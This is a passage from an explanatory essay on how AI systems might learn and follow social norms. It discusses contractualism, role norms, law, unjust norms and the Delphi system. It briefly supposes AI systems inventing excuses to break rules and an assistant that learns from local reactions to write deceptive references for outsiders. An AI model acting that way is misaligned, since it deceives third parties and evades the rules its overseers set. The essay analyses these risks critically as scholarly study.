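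People will also give bad reasons to a robot that accepts reasons for exceptions. Arnold and Scheutz mention a classic paper by Sykes and Matza on how offenders justify breaking norms, for instance by claiming that nobody was hurt or that they were serving a higher purpose. A burglar could tell the robot that smoke was coming from the neighbour's flat. Arnold and Scheutz suggest limiting the kinds of reasons a robot will consider. A supermarket robot, for example, would not reason about medical protocols, even if a doctor helping a customer who had fainted had to. This would make the robot harder to manipulate, but it would also stick to its rules in some emergencies when it shouldn't. The limit matters even if nobody is trying to fool the robot, because a capable system with a task to finish could come up with the same excuses itself.

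### What would people agree to?

*Contractualism* holds that people who want different things can decide what to do by considering what they would all agree to under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to do the same. Because people can't meet to negotiate every decision, the systems would approximate the agreement they would reach, using methods that take more time and computation only when the benefit justifies it.

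The approximation that takes the least effort is to follow a rule, which Levine and colleagues treat as the stored result of an earlier agreement. A machine that understands rules this way can detect when a rule no longer serves its purpose. For example, if a town bans noise after 10 p.m. but all the neighbours are invited to a New Year's Eve party and agree that it can go on later, enforcing the ban that night would protect nobody.

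A more demanding method is *universalisation*, which means imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing. Skipping the queue in a café to pick up a fork takes five seconds, and if everyone who needed a fork did this, the others would hardly notice. But if everyone in a hurry skipped the queue to order lunch, there would soon be no queue, because most people at lunchtime are in a hurry. Levine and colleagues cite experiments on queue-jumping among their evidence that people often understand simple rules as approximate agreements, which would explain why they allow some exceptions and refuse others.

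Universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, can also produce a norm where none exists. One household robot that remembers every passer-by may seem harmless, but if every household robot did so, it would be hard to go anywhere unobserved. The test especially suits AI systems because many copies of the same model are likely to make the same choice.

The most expensive method short of a real meeting is *virtual bargaining*, in which the machine simulates a negotiation between the people affected. One way to define the ideal result is to multiply everyone's gains together. If Δuᵢ(x) is how much better off person *i* would be under plan *x* than without any agreement, the best plan is the one with the highest value of

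Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x).

Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose water is dripping through the ceiling from a locked flat upstairs whose owner is away. If the robot forces the lock, the upstairs owner gains 5, because a new lock costs less than a new floor, and the downstairs neighbour gains 4. If it drills through the ceiling to drain the water, the upstairs owner gains only 1 and the downstairs neighbour gains 10. The product of the gains is 5 × 4 = 20 for forcing the lock and 1 × 10 = 10 for drilling, so the robot forces the lock.

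Levine and colleagues subtract the effort of reaching a decision from the value of its outcome. If simulating the negotiation takes 5 units of effort and looking up the rule takes 1, negotiating about the leak is worth 20 − 5 = 15, while following the rule against entering is worth 0 − 1 = −1. On an ordinary day, both methods would keep the robot out of the flat, but negotiating would take 4 more units of effort. The robot therefore needs a quick way to tell whether the situation is ordinary.

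### A test with forks on the lawn

Levine and colleagues tested these ideas on DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. They developed their instructions using stories in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. In the easy stories, Hank would earn less than $20 for serious damage, such as breaking all the windows. In the hard ones, he would earn more than $1 million for something trivial, such as sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn. A neighbour who could negotiate would presumably allow the forks for a share of the money.

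The main test had 240 stories about AI agents, half of them easy and half hard. In one, an agent has to decide whether to open a colleague's protected file on a shared drive when the colleague can't be reached. The models answered each story under four sets of instructions:

- give a simple yes or no;
- apply the most obvious rules;
- simulate a negotiation;
- simulate a negotiation only if the case is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate, and otherwise apply the rules.

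All four worked almost perfectly on the easy stories. On the hard ones, the models were often wrong when they applied rules and almost always right when they negotiated, but negotiating used the most computation. Letting the models choose a method gave results in between on both accuracy and computation, and it seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

Levine and colleagues decided which answers counted as right, according to what would benefit everyone involved. In every hard story the right answer was to break the rule, and in every easy one it was to obey. In the instructions for negotiating, they told the models to look for mutual benefit and ignore prior assumptions about rights, which nearly revealed how the answers would be scored. The results are good evidence that models can apply this standard when told to, but no evidence that it is the correct standard.

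The protected file is a good reason for doubt. Many people would object to an agent that opened their files whenever it calculated that they would have consented. The calculation could be wrong, and people protect files partly so they don't have to rely on other people's calculations. The instructions also told the models to assume that their answer would not set a precedent, but in practice it might. Arnold and Scheutz point out that customers who see somebody go to the front of a queue may expect the same treatment.

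### Rules and judgment

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, combines rules with judgment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) quotes its reasoning that clear rules make behaviour predictable and easier to evaluate but "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgment can adapt to new ones. According to Anthropic's announcement, the document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritise safety, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight.

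Suppose a robot faces a closed door 10,000 times and, on one of those occasions, somebody inside needs rescuing. Staying out that time does 1,000 units of harm, and entering uninvited at any other time does 1 unit. A robot that never enters causes 1,000 units of harm in total. A robot that uses its judgment, always recognises the emergency, but wrongly enters 2% of the other times causes only about 200.

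Now suppose the door leads to a laboratory's store of dangerous viruses, and one wrong entry loses 1,000,000. Following the rule still loses 1,000, but using judgment loses far more, even if the robot is wrong only once in 10,000 times. The robot should therefore use judgment at the flat and follow the rule at the laboratory, even though an emergency is equally likely at both.

This division works only if somebody has foreseen what is dangerous. A firm rule about viruses does not cover an equally dangerous technology that nobody had thought of when they wrote the rule, so the machine has to rely on its judgment in that case.

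### Do value judgments come back in?

The reader who compared AI systems to octopuses thought that these remedies erase the difference between norms and values. The reader argued that a machine that followed norms literally would exploit their wording like a bad lawyer, so whatever stops it from doing this must be what makes things go well. They also argued that learning the spirit of the law takes basically the same computations as learning human values and has the same pitfalls. Zhi-Xuan disagreed, expecting that a machine could learn the limits of each role as implied terms, partly through universalisation, without learning everyone's preferences.

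Negotiation still requires value judgments, but on a smaller scale than ambitious value learning does. To negotiate about the leak, the robot has to estimate what two neighbours want done about the water, but not what they want from life. Somebody also has to decide how to combine the estimates. If the robot had added the gains instead of multiplying them, drilling would have won by 11 to 9. Levine and colleagues acknowledge other standards, including total benefit and principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Choosing between them is a moral decision that a machine can't avoid by observing more norms.

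The remedies also weaken the safety argument. The household's limit on bleach worked even though the robot had no information about fumes. If the same robot predicted what would happen if everyone used 100 capfuls a day, it would expect very clean kitchens and no harm from fumes. A machine that reasons about purposes, consequences or agreements again depends on its own model of what is good for people, and norms were supposed to make this unnecessary.

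Zhi-Xuan suggested that machines should ask people about norms they are unsure of, and should generally need consent before acting on a revised norm. Somebody has to decide whose consent counts, but this safeguard seems sensible when a decision can wait, as it can with the new disinfectant.

In the case of the burning flat, there is no time to wait, so the machine has to use its own judgment or stay outside. Someone could die if it stays outside, but people could still correct the machine, so Shah's limited claim about catastrophe still holds. Missing norms and norms made for humans threaten the claim more, because they leave a machine with too much freedom rather than too little. It therefore seems reasonable to let machines break a norm on their own only when the worst outcome of a mistake is small and reversible, such as a broken door.

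### Assistants that hold on to the past

Asking people works less well if the machines have influenced the answers. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind modelled what might happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant that both learned and influenced its user's values. The model represents three sets of values as positions in space: the person's current values, the assistant's estimate of them, and the values that would serve the person best in present conditions. The third position, called the environment, drifts as society and technology change.

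In a simplified version, without social influence or random changes, two things happen at each step:

1. The assistant's estimate moves a fraction *l* of the way towards the person's current values.
2. The person's values move a fraction *w* of the way towards the environment, because experience teaches them what works, and are also pulled a fraction *a* of the way towards the assistant's estimate.

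If the environment drifts at a steady speed *v*, the person and the assistant eventually move at the same speed but stay behind. For the assistant's estimate to move by *v* at each step, it must trail the person by *v*/*l*. It therefore pulls the person back by *av*/*l*. The person's learning has to make up for this pull as well as for the drift, so

*w* × lag = *v* + *av*/*l*, which gives lag = *v*(1 + *a*/*l*)/*w*.

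The table gives the lag for *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1.

| Assistant's influence, *a* | Assistant's update rate, *l* | Person's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.10 |

Modest influence from a slow assistant triples the lag, while an assistant that updates ten times faster increases it by only a fifth. Tomašev and colleagues proved that in this version of the model, more influence always makes the person worse off as long as the environment keeps drifting.

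People in the model judge an assistant by how well it agrees with them, so they don't abandon a bad one. With an update rate of 0.05, the assistant trails its user by 0.2. At the default sensitivity to disagreement, users would still rely on it about 82% of the time, however far both had fallen behind the world. In a simulation of a sudden large change, people with weakly influential assistants (*a* = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with strongly influential ones (*a* = 0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using them.

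This is a model of users' values, so it bears on norms only by analogy. One extension comes closer, because its environment also moves towards the average of what people currently value, as institutions and customs do. If the environment moves a tenth of the way at each step, and the other numbers are as in the first two rows of the table, society changes more slowly than it would under outside conditions alone. It changes half as fast if the assistants have no influence, and a quarter as fast if *a* = 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

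Norm-following machines could have a similar effect without persuading anybody. Newcomers learn norms by watching others, as they did in Oldenburg and Tan's orchard. If robots did most of the cleaning and driving and followed the norms of the year they were trained, children would grow up watching the old norms in use. Such machines could make norms change more slowly even as they made the world change faster, which would make Shah's condition even harder to meet.

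Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should update faster and reduce its influence when its user falls behind a changing environment. This works in the simulation because the program has access to the environment's current state. A real assistant would have to guess that state and judge whether catching up was a good idea. The model assumes that the environment always moves in the right direction, but Tomašev and colleagues note that a society can drift towards weaker protection of human rights, and then an assistant that held on to the past might do some good.

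## Which norms should an AI system follow?

Shah proposed that AI systems learn the norms of human society, but households, workplaces, religious groups, online communities and nations each have their own norms about which behaviour is wrong, and most people belong to several of these groups. Even a system that had learned all these norms perfectly would still need a way to choose between them when they conflict.

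Suppose a warehouse manager wants to get rid of a forklift driver who has caused two accidents. The manager tells the company's AI assistant about the accidents and asks it to draft a reference calling the driver careful, so that another warehouse will hire him. Everyone in the manager's department writes references like this, except one colleague whose honesty the others resent. Company policy requires accurate references. The other warehouse expects to be able to rely on them, and its staff would have to work near the driver.

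Societies have some rules about which group decides what. In the United States, for example, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly, but it may not beat their children. The assistant has no obvious rule of this kind for deciding whether a reference is the department's own business.

### The reactions of the community

Hadfield wants AI systems to follow the norms of the community they work in and to infer those norms from how people react. *Normative competence* is her term for the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust. Developers can't replace this ability with a list of norms, because any list has gaps and goes out of date.

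Hadfield and her collaborators have also defined this ability mathematically. At first the system doesn't know how the community classifies acts or how people respond to violations. The classification, C, can be taken as 1 for a punishable act and 0 for a permitted one. The system gives each possibility a probability, updates the probabilities as it watches, and chooses the actions with the best expected payoff after sanctions. It is competent to within ε if, averaged over the communities it might join, it does at most ε worse than a system that knew their norms from the start. ε can't fall to zero if the system can learn a rule only by breaking it.

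A competent assistant might still write the misleading letter. Suppose the letter is worth 10 to the company, and the company would lose 200 if the other warehouse found out, which has a 2% chance of happening. The expected loss is only 4, so writing the letter pays. Hadfield and her collaborators therefore also want *normative compliance*, which means keeping to the community's classification even when nobody is likely to punish a violation. They measure failures of compliance by the number of extra violations a system can expect to commit:

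(expected Σ γᵗ C(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) for the system) − (the same sum for a member who behaves as the community's settled norms require).

Here *sₜ* and *aₜ* are the situation and the action at step *t*, and γ makes later violations count less. If C classes the letter as a violation, writing it raises the total whether or not anyone finds out.

But the department's version of C permits the letter. The assistant can observe sanctions only against the honest colleague, and the other warehouse can't object because it doesn't know the letter is false. An assistant that inferred norms from the reactions around it would learn to deceive outsiders.

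Hadfield proposes giving AI systems access to institutions that classify behaviour for a wider group. In small foraging bands, people can settle what counts as wrong by talking it over. Larger societies contain more disagreement, so they need an identifiable body, such as a court, whose rulings everyone can use. Hadfield and Weingast argued that people will help enforce such rulings only if the body has certain qualities, including clarity, stability and neutrality.

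For AI, Hadfield and her collaborators propose *model specification institutions*. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write a document setting out acceptable behaviour, produce training examples, and answer questions that AI systems ask while working. Members would be chosen through democratic procedures, not by AI developers. An association of warehouse companies might set one up and rule that job references must mention serious accidents. If an AI assistant then asked about an accident from ten years ago, the institution could put the question to a human jury or predict what a jury would decide.

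AI systems would also help enforce the rulings, for instance by refusing to deal with a company known for false references. Hadfield and her collaborators worry that if AI agents replaced human trading partners and overlooked such conduct, people would have less reason to behave well.

This would solve the assistant's problem if the right institution existed and the company belonged to it. However, companies could stay out of a trade association's scheme, and those that profit from misleading references have the least reason to join. Hadfield and her collaborators would let governments impose requirements where a political community decides that companies should have no choice, and the law would then settle the conflict.

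### The norms of the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base the norms on the system's role instead of its surroundings. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. In their account, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what its user wants, and it helps the user think through hard choices without making those choices for them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse a request to harm them. The company's assistant would then decline to call the driver careful, but could offer to confirm his job title and dates of employment.

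Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train models on role norms, although developers usually describe this as teaching human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they chose. These raters mostly answer narrower questions than which answer they like, such as which one follows the instructions better or is more truthful. A rater who would love to receive a flattering reference can still mark one down for being false. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a judgment of "goodness-of-a-kind" because the rater judges whether something is good *as an answer*, not whether it is good for the rater.

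In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that raters can work like jurors, who apply rules that somebody else wrote. Here the rules come from the developer, who hires the raters and tells them what to look for. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, they hold that the ratings need not express personal preferences. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want role norms to come from an agreement among the people affected, and ratings based on the developer's rules don't show that those people have agreed to them.

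The choice of raters can matter as much as the instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that training on ratings from many people is equivalent to a *Borda count*, a voting method that gives each option points according to its rank. Suppose ten raters each rank three references, giving 2 points to the best, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst. Raters who think like managers put the glowing reference first, the bland one second and the one that mentions the accidents last. Raters who think like warehouse staff put the bland one first, the one that mentions the accidents second and the glowing one last.

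| Raters | Glowing | Bland | Mentions accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 like managers, 4 like staff | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| 7 like managers, 3 like staff | 14 | 13 | 3 |

Replacing one rater changes the winner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may often be better to choose raters from the people most directly at risk, or to give some people a veto. For example, they would consider giving copyright holders a veto even if most users would enjoy a model that copied protected stories. A similar veto for warehouse staff would rule out the glowing reference, no matter how many managers liked it.

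If people can't agree on a system's norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think each group can often run its own system with little harm. That works for a system that affects only its users, but a reference is meant to influence somebody outside the company. When a system could seriously harm outsiders, the researchers hope the parties will at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

The name of a role also leaves open much of what the role requires. Many human assistants have typed letters they knew were misleading, and some people would say this was part of the job. The manager could also tell the system that it was a ghostwriter, whose role is to put the client's opinions into words. Someone has to decide which role the system really has, and it should not be the manager.

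### What is appropriate here

Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that alignment is the right goal, because they think it encourages researchers to look for an objective that everybody secretly shares. They believe people will go on disagreeing about values but manage to live together because norms, courts and legislatures keep their conflicts under control. They therefore argue that an AI system should do what is *appropriate* in its context.

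Leibo and colleagues give the example of a phone with two apps that run on the same language model, one for technical support and one for writing comedy. A rude joke is appropriate in the comedy app but not in the technical support app, and the user accepts an app's norms by choosing it. They would like communities and developers to adapt copies of a shared model in this way. The model's provider would handle basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and governments would regulate the whole arrangement.

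*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of how people know what is appropriate. It proposes that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model predicts the next words of a text. A person works out what kind of situation they are in and what kind of person they are, and then asks, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The theory needs no utility function. It treats weighing costs and benefits as itself a norm, one that economists and managers learn because their colleagues expect it of them.

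The assistant could ask itself the same question, but the answer would depend on how it described the situation. An assistant in this department writes a glowing letter, while an employee giving information to a stranger tells the truth, or at least is supposed to. If the manager's request began with the goal of cutting accident costs this quarter, the most natural continuation might be a letter that gets rid of the driver.

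Leibo and colleagues' definition of a norm helps to choose between these descriptions. They count behaviour as normative only if a conventional pattern of approval or disapproval supports it among people who are mostly strangers. This excludes the habits of a family or a circle of friends, and perhaps those of a department. Their 2024 paper applies a similar idea to personal assistants. An owner might set up an assistant to use racist slurs in private, but once it talks to somebody else, what is appropriate depends on the group's norms. By this reasoning, the department's tolerance no longer matters once the letter goes to someone outside the department.

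Leibo and colleagues leave the hardest conflicts open. They consider an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and ask whether the provider of the underlying model should prevent this. They conclude that no single answer fits every such case and that people will debate the question for a long time. This is a fair answer, but the theory therefore doesn't specify which group should win when a community and a powerful company disagree.

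A written policy may not be enough to make the assistant honest either. Leibo and colleagues distinguish *explicit* norms, which people can state as rules, from *implicit* ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. They argue that people usually follow the implicit norm when the two conflict, because they can reason their way out of a stated duty but can change a habit only through repetition. They draw a parallel with language models, in which training shapes behaviour more reliably than written instructions do. If most of the references in the assistant's training data were glowing, an instruction to be accurate might have little effect.

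AI systems could also change the conventions they are supposed to follow. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority made up about 25% of the group. If the threshold were similar for reference letters, a single popular assistant that wrote a quarter of them might determine how honest such letters were in general.

The theory's account of human behaviour is still mostly an argument. Leibo and colleagues present it as simpler than theories based on rewards, but they report no new experiments, and they only conjecture that newcomers will adopt a population's norms. They also acknowledge that appropriate behaviour can be discriminatory or harmful.

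### Correct behaviour without a final judge

The manager's approval, the department's resentment, the raters' scores and a jury's verdict could all be wrong about the letter. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed a research agenda for machines that have to learn from such imperfect sources. His target is *normativity*, or correct behaviour, which is close to what people mean by "should". Demski thinks norms come out of a complex negotiation between people, so norms may not maximise anything. A review of the agenda by Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman distinguishes normativity from both value learning and imitation. A machine that imitated the department would copy its bad habit.

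Demski assumes that no feedback is perfect and that no formula for learning from feedback is perfect either. The machine therefore has to accept corrections at several levels:

- The manager approves a glowing letter, which suggests that such letters are acceptable.
- An auditor explains that managers approve whatever suits them, so their approval is poor evidence.
- A driver's representative points out that auditors never hear from drivers, so the assistant should not rely on auditors alone.

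A correction at a higher level can undo much of what the assistant learned earlier. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that glowing letters are acceptable and assumes that managers are four times as likely to approve an acceptable letter as an unacceptable one. Three approvals raise the odds to 4³ = 64 to 1. If the auditor then convinces the assistant that managers approve both kinds equally often, the approvals are no longer evidence either way, and the odds return to even.

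There is no highest level, because people can always question how the machine learned its latest lesson. Nobody could supply feedback at infinitely many levels, so Demski wants lessons from one level to carry over to others. For instance, if the assistant has learned that managers judge badly when they have a stake in the outcome, it might treat auditors with the same caution. People should also be able to correct both a letter and the reasoning that led to it.

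This agenda makes more allowance for fallible feedback than the other proposals do. It lets the assistant revise everything, but it doesn't specify who has the standing to correct the assistant. A manager can give high-level feedback too, by telling the assistant that auditors don't understand the business. The assistant then has to decide whom to believe, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that it can't do so without some assumption from outside the feedback.

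### The law

The law offers a more definite answer, because people have written much of it down and agreed on how to change it. Leibo and colleagues borrow the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term *secondary rules* for rules about making and changing other rules. Under such rules, a legislature can require seat belts from a certain date. The law also determines which court decides a dispute between groups that don't accept each other's norms. For these reasons, some researchers have called for "law-following" AI.

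In many countries, the other warehouse could sue if it relied on a deliberately false reference and suffered a loss, so the assistant would have a legal reason to refuse. The manager might then ask for a letter that truthfully praises the driver's punctuality and leaves out the accidents. Whether that is lawful may depend on the country, the seriousness of the accidents and how a court interprets the wording. Hadfield and her collaborators consider such gaps in the law unavoidable because laws have to be general, and applying a general rule to a new case takes judgment.

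The law also doesn't cover most of what people expect from each other, such as how the company's assistant should address the driver. And statutes are an imperfect guide to the rules a community actually follows, because every law depends on people choosing to apply it. If the police won't arrest, prosecutors won't prosecute and voters don't mind, a law has little effect, and an AI system couldn't learn this from the statutes alone.

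Still, laws can change norms as well as record them. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, which let researchers compare attitudes before and after each change. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that legalisation itself helped to shift opinion. An AI system that waited for customs to change before it respected a new law would slow such reforms.

### Evidence and conflict

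The proposals differ most in what they treat as evidence of a norm and in who has the last word.

| What the system follows | Evidence of a norm | How to settle a conflict | The misleading reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The community's norms | Sanctions, and rulings by institutions that classify behaviour | An institution that the groups recognise decides | Writes it, unless a wider institution rules against it |
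| The norms of its role | Standards that the people affected have agreed or would agree | Negotiation, perhaps with vetoes for those most at risk | Declines and offers an honest letter |
| What is appropriate | Approval and disapproval among strangers | Separate contexts where possible, otherwise compromise and toleration | Probably declines, because the letter is for a stranger |
| Normativity | Feedback at every level, none of it final | Learning which feedback to trust | Depends on who corrects it |
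| The law | Statutes and court rulings | Courts and legislatures | Declines to state a falsehood, but may leave out the accidents |

In the warehouse example, the outcome depends mainly on whether people who don't deal with the assistant count. The assistant hears from the manager all day but never from anyone at the other warehouse, so any method that learns from whatever feedback arrives will favour the people who deploy the system. Role norms and the law correct for this because people, including outsiders, can settle them in advance. Live reactions are better for local matters that negotiators and legislators wouldn't think of, such as whether the department prefers short letters.

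A sensible rule would be to let a group's own norms govern whatever affects only its members, and to use norms it shares with outsiders for everything else. Under this rule, the department can decide how long its references are, but not whether they have to be true. However, people disagree about what affects them. Leibo and colleagues expect some users to be outraged by the existence of an app that follows norms they reject, even if they never open it.

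## What if the norms are unjust?

A norm can be clear, widely shared and strictly enforced, and still be unjust. Over a month, a robot waiter in a 1950s café in the American South might watch the staff seat white customers and turn black customers away. It might then see a new waitress serve a black customer, the regulars complain, and the owner fire her. If the robot is good at inferring norms and follows the ones it infers, it will also refuse to serve black customers.

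The robot has learned the norm correctly. The group's reactions are evidence that the norm exists, but they don't establish whether it is right, and further complaints wouldn't either. Many of the problems with learning norms shrink as the machine learns better, but this one grows, because a robot that had learned the norm less well might have served somebody by accident.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines to be able to predict a community's reactions, whatever its norms are. The prediction itself is harmless, and a civil rights lawyer would find it useful. The problem is their further proposal that the machine treat the community's disapproval as a reason against an action.

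### Why unjust norms last

Harmful norms may not die out by themselves. In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1992) describe a mathematical model in which some people punish anyone who breaks a rule, and also anyone who fails to punish. Once such people are common, they can keep almost any behaviour going, even if it benefits nobody, as long as being punished leaves people worse off than complying does.

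Suppose the town has 20 cafés, and each could earn an extra $10 a week by serving black customers. If one does, the other 19 owners shun it, which costs it $1 a week per owner in lost favours and referrals, so it gains $10 and loses $19. An owner who finds shunning a nuisance could refuse to join in, but the remaining 18 would then shun that owner too. So all 20 cafés turn black customers away and together give up $200 a week, in addition to the harm the norm does to the people they turn away. The same threats could uphold a norm of serving everybody, or an arbitrary norm such as painting the door green.

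Boyd and Richerson were studying the evolution of cooperation, so applying their result to AI extends it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe someone who discovers that a pill made them believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but the person has lost their justification for it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. Dale and Saad use the example to question values that people hold because of natural selection. A similar argument applies to norms. If punishment can sustain just and unjust norms equally well, a norm's survival is no evidence that it is just.

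That may be slightly too strong, because people resist norms that hurt them, and a group with very harmful norms may decline or lose members. But this pressure comes mostly from people who can resist or leave.

A norm can even persist when most people privately oppose it. Suppose 14 of the 20 owners privately want to serve everyone, but each believes that only three others agree. Each then expects 16 owners to shun a café that breaks the norm, at a cost of $16 a week, so all 14 comply. Their compliance reinforces their false beliefs about each other. If the local newspaper printed the results of a secret ballot, the norm could collapse without any owner's preferences changing. Each of the 14 would expect only the six real supporters to shun them, so serving everyone would leave them $4 a week better off.

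The landlords in the 1972 study, who were all willing to rent to unmarried couples, had misjudged each other in the same way. A robot that learned from behaviour and sanctions would count all 20 owners who uphold the café norm as evidence for it. A machine that could question people in confidence might discover what they privately think, and could even publish it, but it would then be helping to change the norm instead of following it.

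### What tireless followers would take away

People enforce norms inconsistently. They get bored, feel sorry for the offender or pretend not to have noticed. If each of the other 19 owners shunned an offender only half the time, serving everyone would cost $9.50 a week on average and earn $10, so an owner might try it. If AI systems managed the other owners' dealings and never overlooked a violation, serving everyone would cost $19 every week. The AI enforcement that Hadfield and her collaborators propose makes sense for norms against fraud, but it would also preserve norms that would have died out under less consistent enforcement.

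Tireless compliance could do similar damage, because a robot that always followed a town's norms would never join a protest that broke them. In February 1960, four black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed after the staff refused to serve them. Others joined them, sit-ins spread to other cities, and in July the store began to serve black customers at the counter.

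Machines that only follow norms also make it harder for dissenters to reach a critical mass. Suppose changing a norm takes 25% of a community, the threshold in the experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite. If 60% of the community were machines that never started a change, dissenters would need to win over 62.5% of the people, because 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625. If 80% were machines, people would make up only 20% of the community and would fall short even if they all agreed. The experiment was about arbitrary conventions, so the threshold for a bitterly contested norm could be different, but machines that never dissent would still raise the share of people needed to change it.

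Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) also argue, in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, that a society keeps forming its ethical views through disagreement. Their examples are the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of LGBTQ+ people. They were criticising a real system that had learned from people's moral judgments.

### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that gave moral verdicts on situations people typed into its public website. Its developers had trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million judgments of everyday conduct, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The judgments came mainly from educated, white Americans.

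Delphi predicted such judgments well. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports that Delphi matched the crowd on 92.8% of examples it had not seen in training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Delphi answered "it's wrong" to killing a bear. The answer changed to "it's okay" if the aim was to save a child, but not if the aim was to please a child.

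Visitors soon found worse answers. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it seemed easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from Delphi, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* repeats an example that Delphi's developers had reported themselves, in which Delphi called genocide "okay" if it created jobs.

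Answers like that one are poor examples of the objection. Few of the crowdworkers can have approved of genocide to create jobs, so Delphi had failed to learn their norms. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that such failures do not count against crowdsourcing itself, because a system better at identifying what matters in a situation would avoid them. Newer models would probably avoid most of them, since they already predict Americans' average ratings better than nearly any individual does.

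*Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi's answers to standard questionnaires about morality, despite some inconsistencies, tended to mirror the moral principles associated with the demographic groups that had supplied the judgments it learned from. A more accurate Delphi would presumably have mirrored those principles more closely.

Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project. Delphi's developers had described it as a model of *descriptive* ethics, meaning what people think is right. Talat and colleagues replied that a verdict such as "it's wrong" is a prescription, even if it comes from a model of other people's opinions. They also objected to treating the average opinion as correct. Averaging works when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, because the ox has a weight and people's errors tend to cancel out, but shared prejudices don't cancel out. Talat and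 colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe.

Suppose only 40% of a town's residents think cafés should serve everyone, and a developer labels each situation by a majority vote among randomly chosen residents. A panel of three would favour equal service about 35% of the time, a panel of 11 about 25% of the time, and a panel of 101 only about 2% of the time. Larger panels reflect the town's majority opinion more reliably, so they are less likely to give the right answer when that opinion is unjust.

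In a later version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) called such systems dangerous because they foreclose debate. A user cannot argue with the crowd behind a verdict, and no particular person is responsible for it. Talat and colleagues would prefer safety measures that, like seat belts, work without moral reasoning. Their criticism applies directly to norm learning, but such measures could only partly replace it, because a robot waiter, for example, would still have to decide who gets a table.

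In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model built on crowdsourced judgments can pick up the crowd's shared prejudices, and say that they don't necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank. They still defend starting from people's judgments, because abstract rules are hard to implement in machines and because this approach limits the influence of the researchers' own values. But they think principles should constrain the result, following the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. He later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgments.

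This is a sensible reply, but it gives up some of the neutrality that was part of the method's appeal. Somebody has to choose the principles and decide when they override the crowd's judgments. The developers had already made some similar choices when they selected the data, for instance by including 28,000 judgments from a collection about social bias.

### Is an unjust norm a catastrophe?

Shah claimed only that norm following might prevent mistakes so bad that people can no longer learn and build better systems. A robot that turns away black customers does them a serious wrong, but people can overturn the norm and retrain the robot. Dale and Saad similarly think that if an error in an AI system's values is not too dire, what matters is that people eventually overcome it. They would rather have powerful AI systems change their values too little than too much, because one wrong change could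 make a safe system dangerous.

This reply is convincing for one robot in one café. But societies have had norms that permitted slavery and genocide, which are catastrophes by any ordinary standard, even if people later built something better. The reply also assumes people can still fight the norm. If machines did most of the serving, hiring and enforcing, fighting it would be harder, and an unjust norm could become the kind of permanent mistake Shah wanted to avoid.

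Even Shah's limited claim needs a moral standard from outside the norms. "People" may still be able to correct the system even when those it harms have no vote and little influence. Anyone who finds this acceptable for now is judging how much that harm matters, and the town's norms are a bad guide to that judgment.

### Would learned values be any better?

Prejudice affects values as well as norms. Dale and Saad point out that some people are sadists, and argue that humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They are discussing preferences in general, but their argument also counts against learning values instead of norms because norms can be unjust. A robot that learned a bigoted café owner's values would try to keep black customers out even when nobody was watching.

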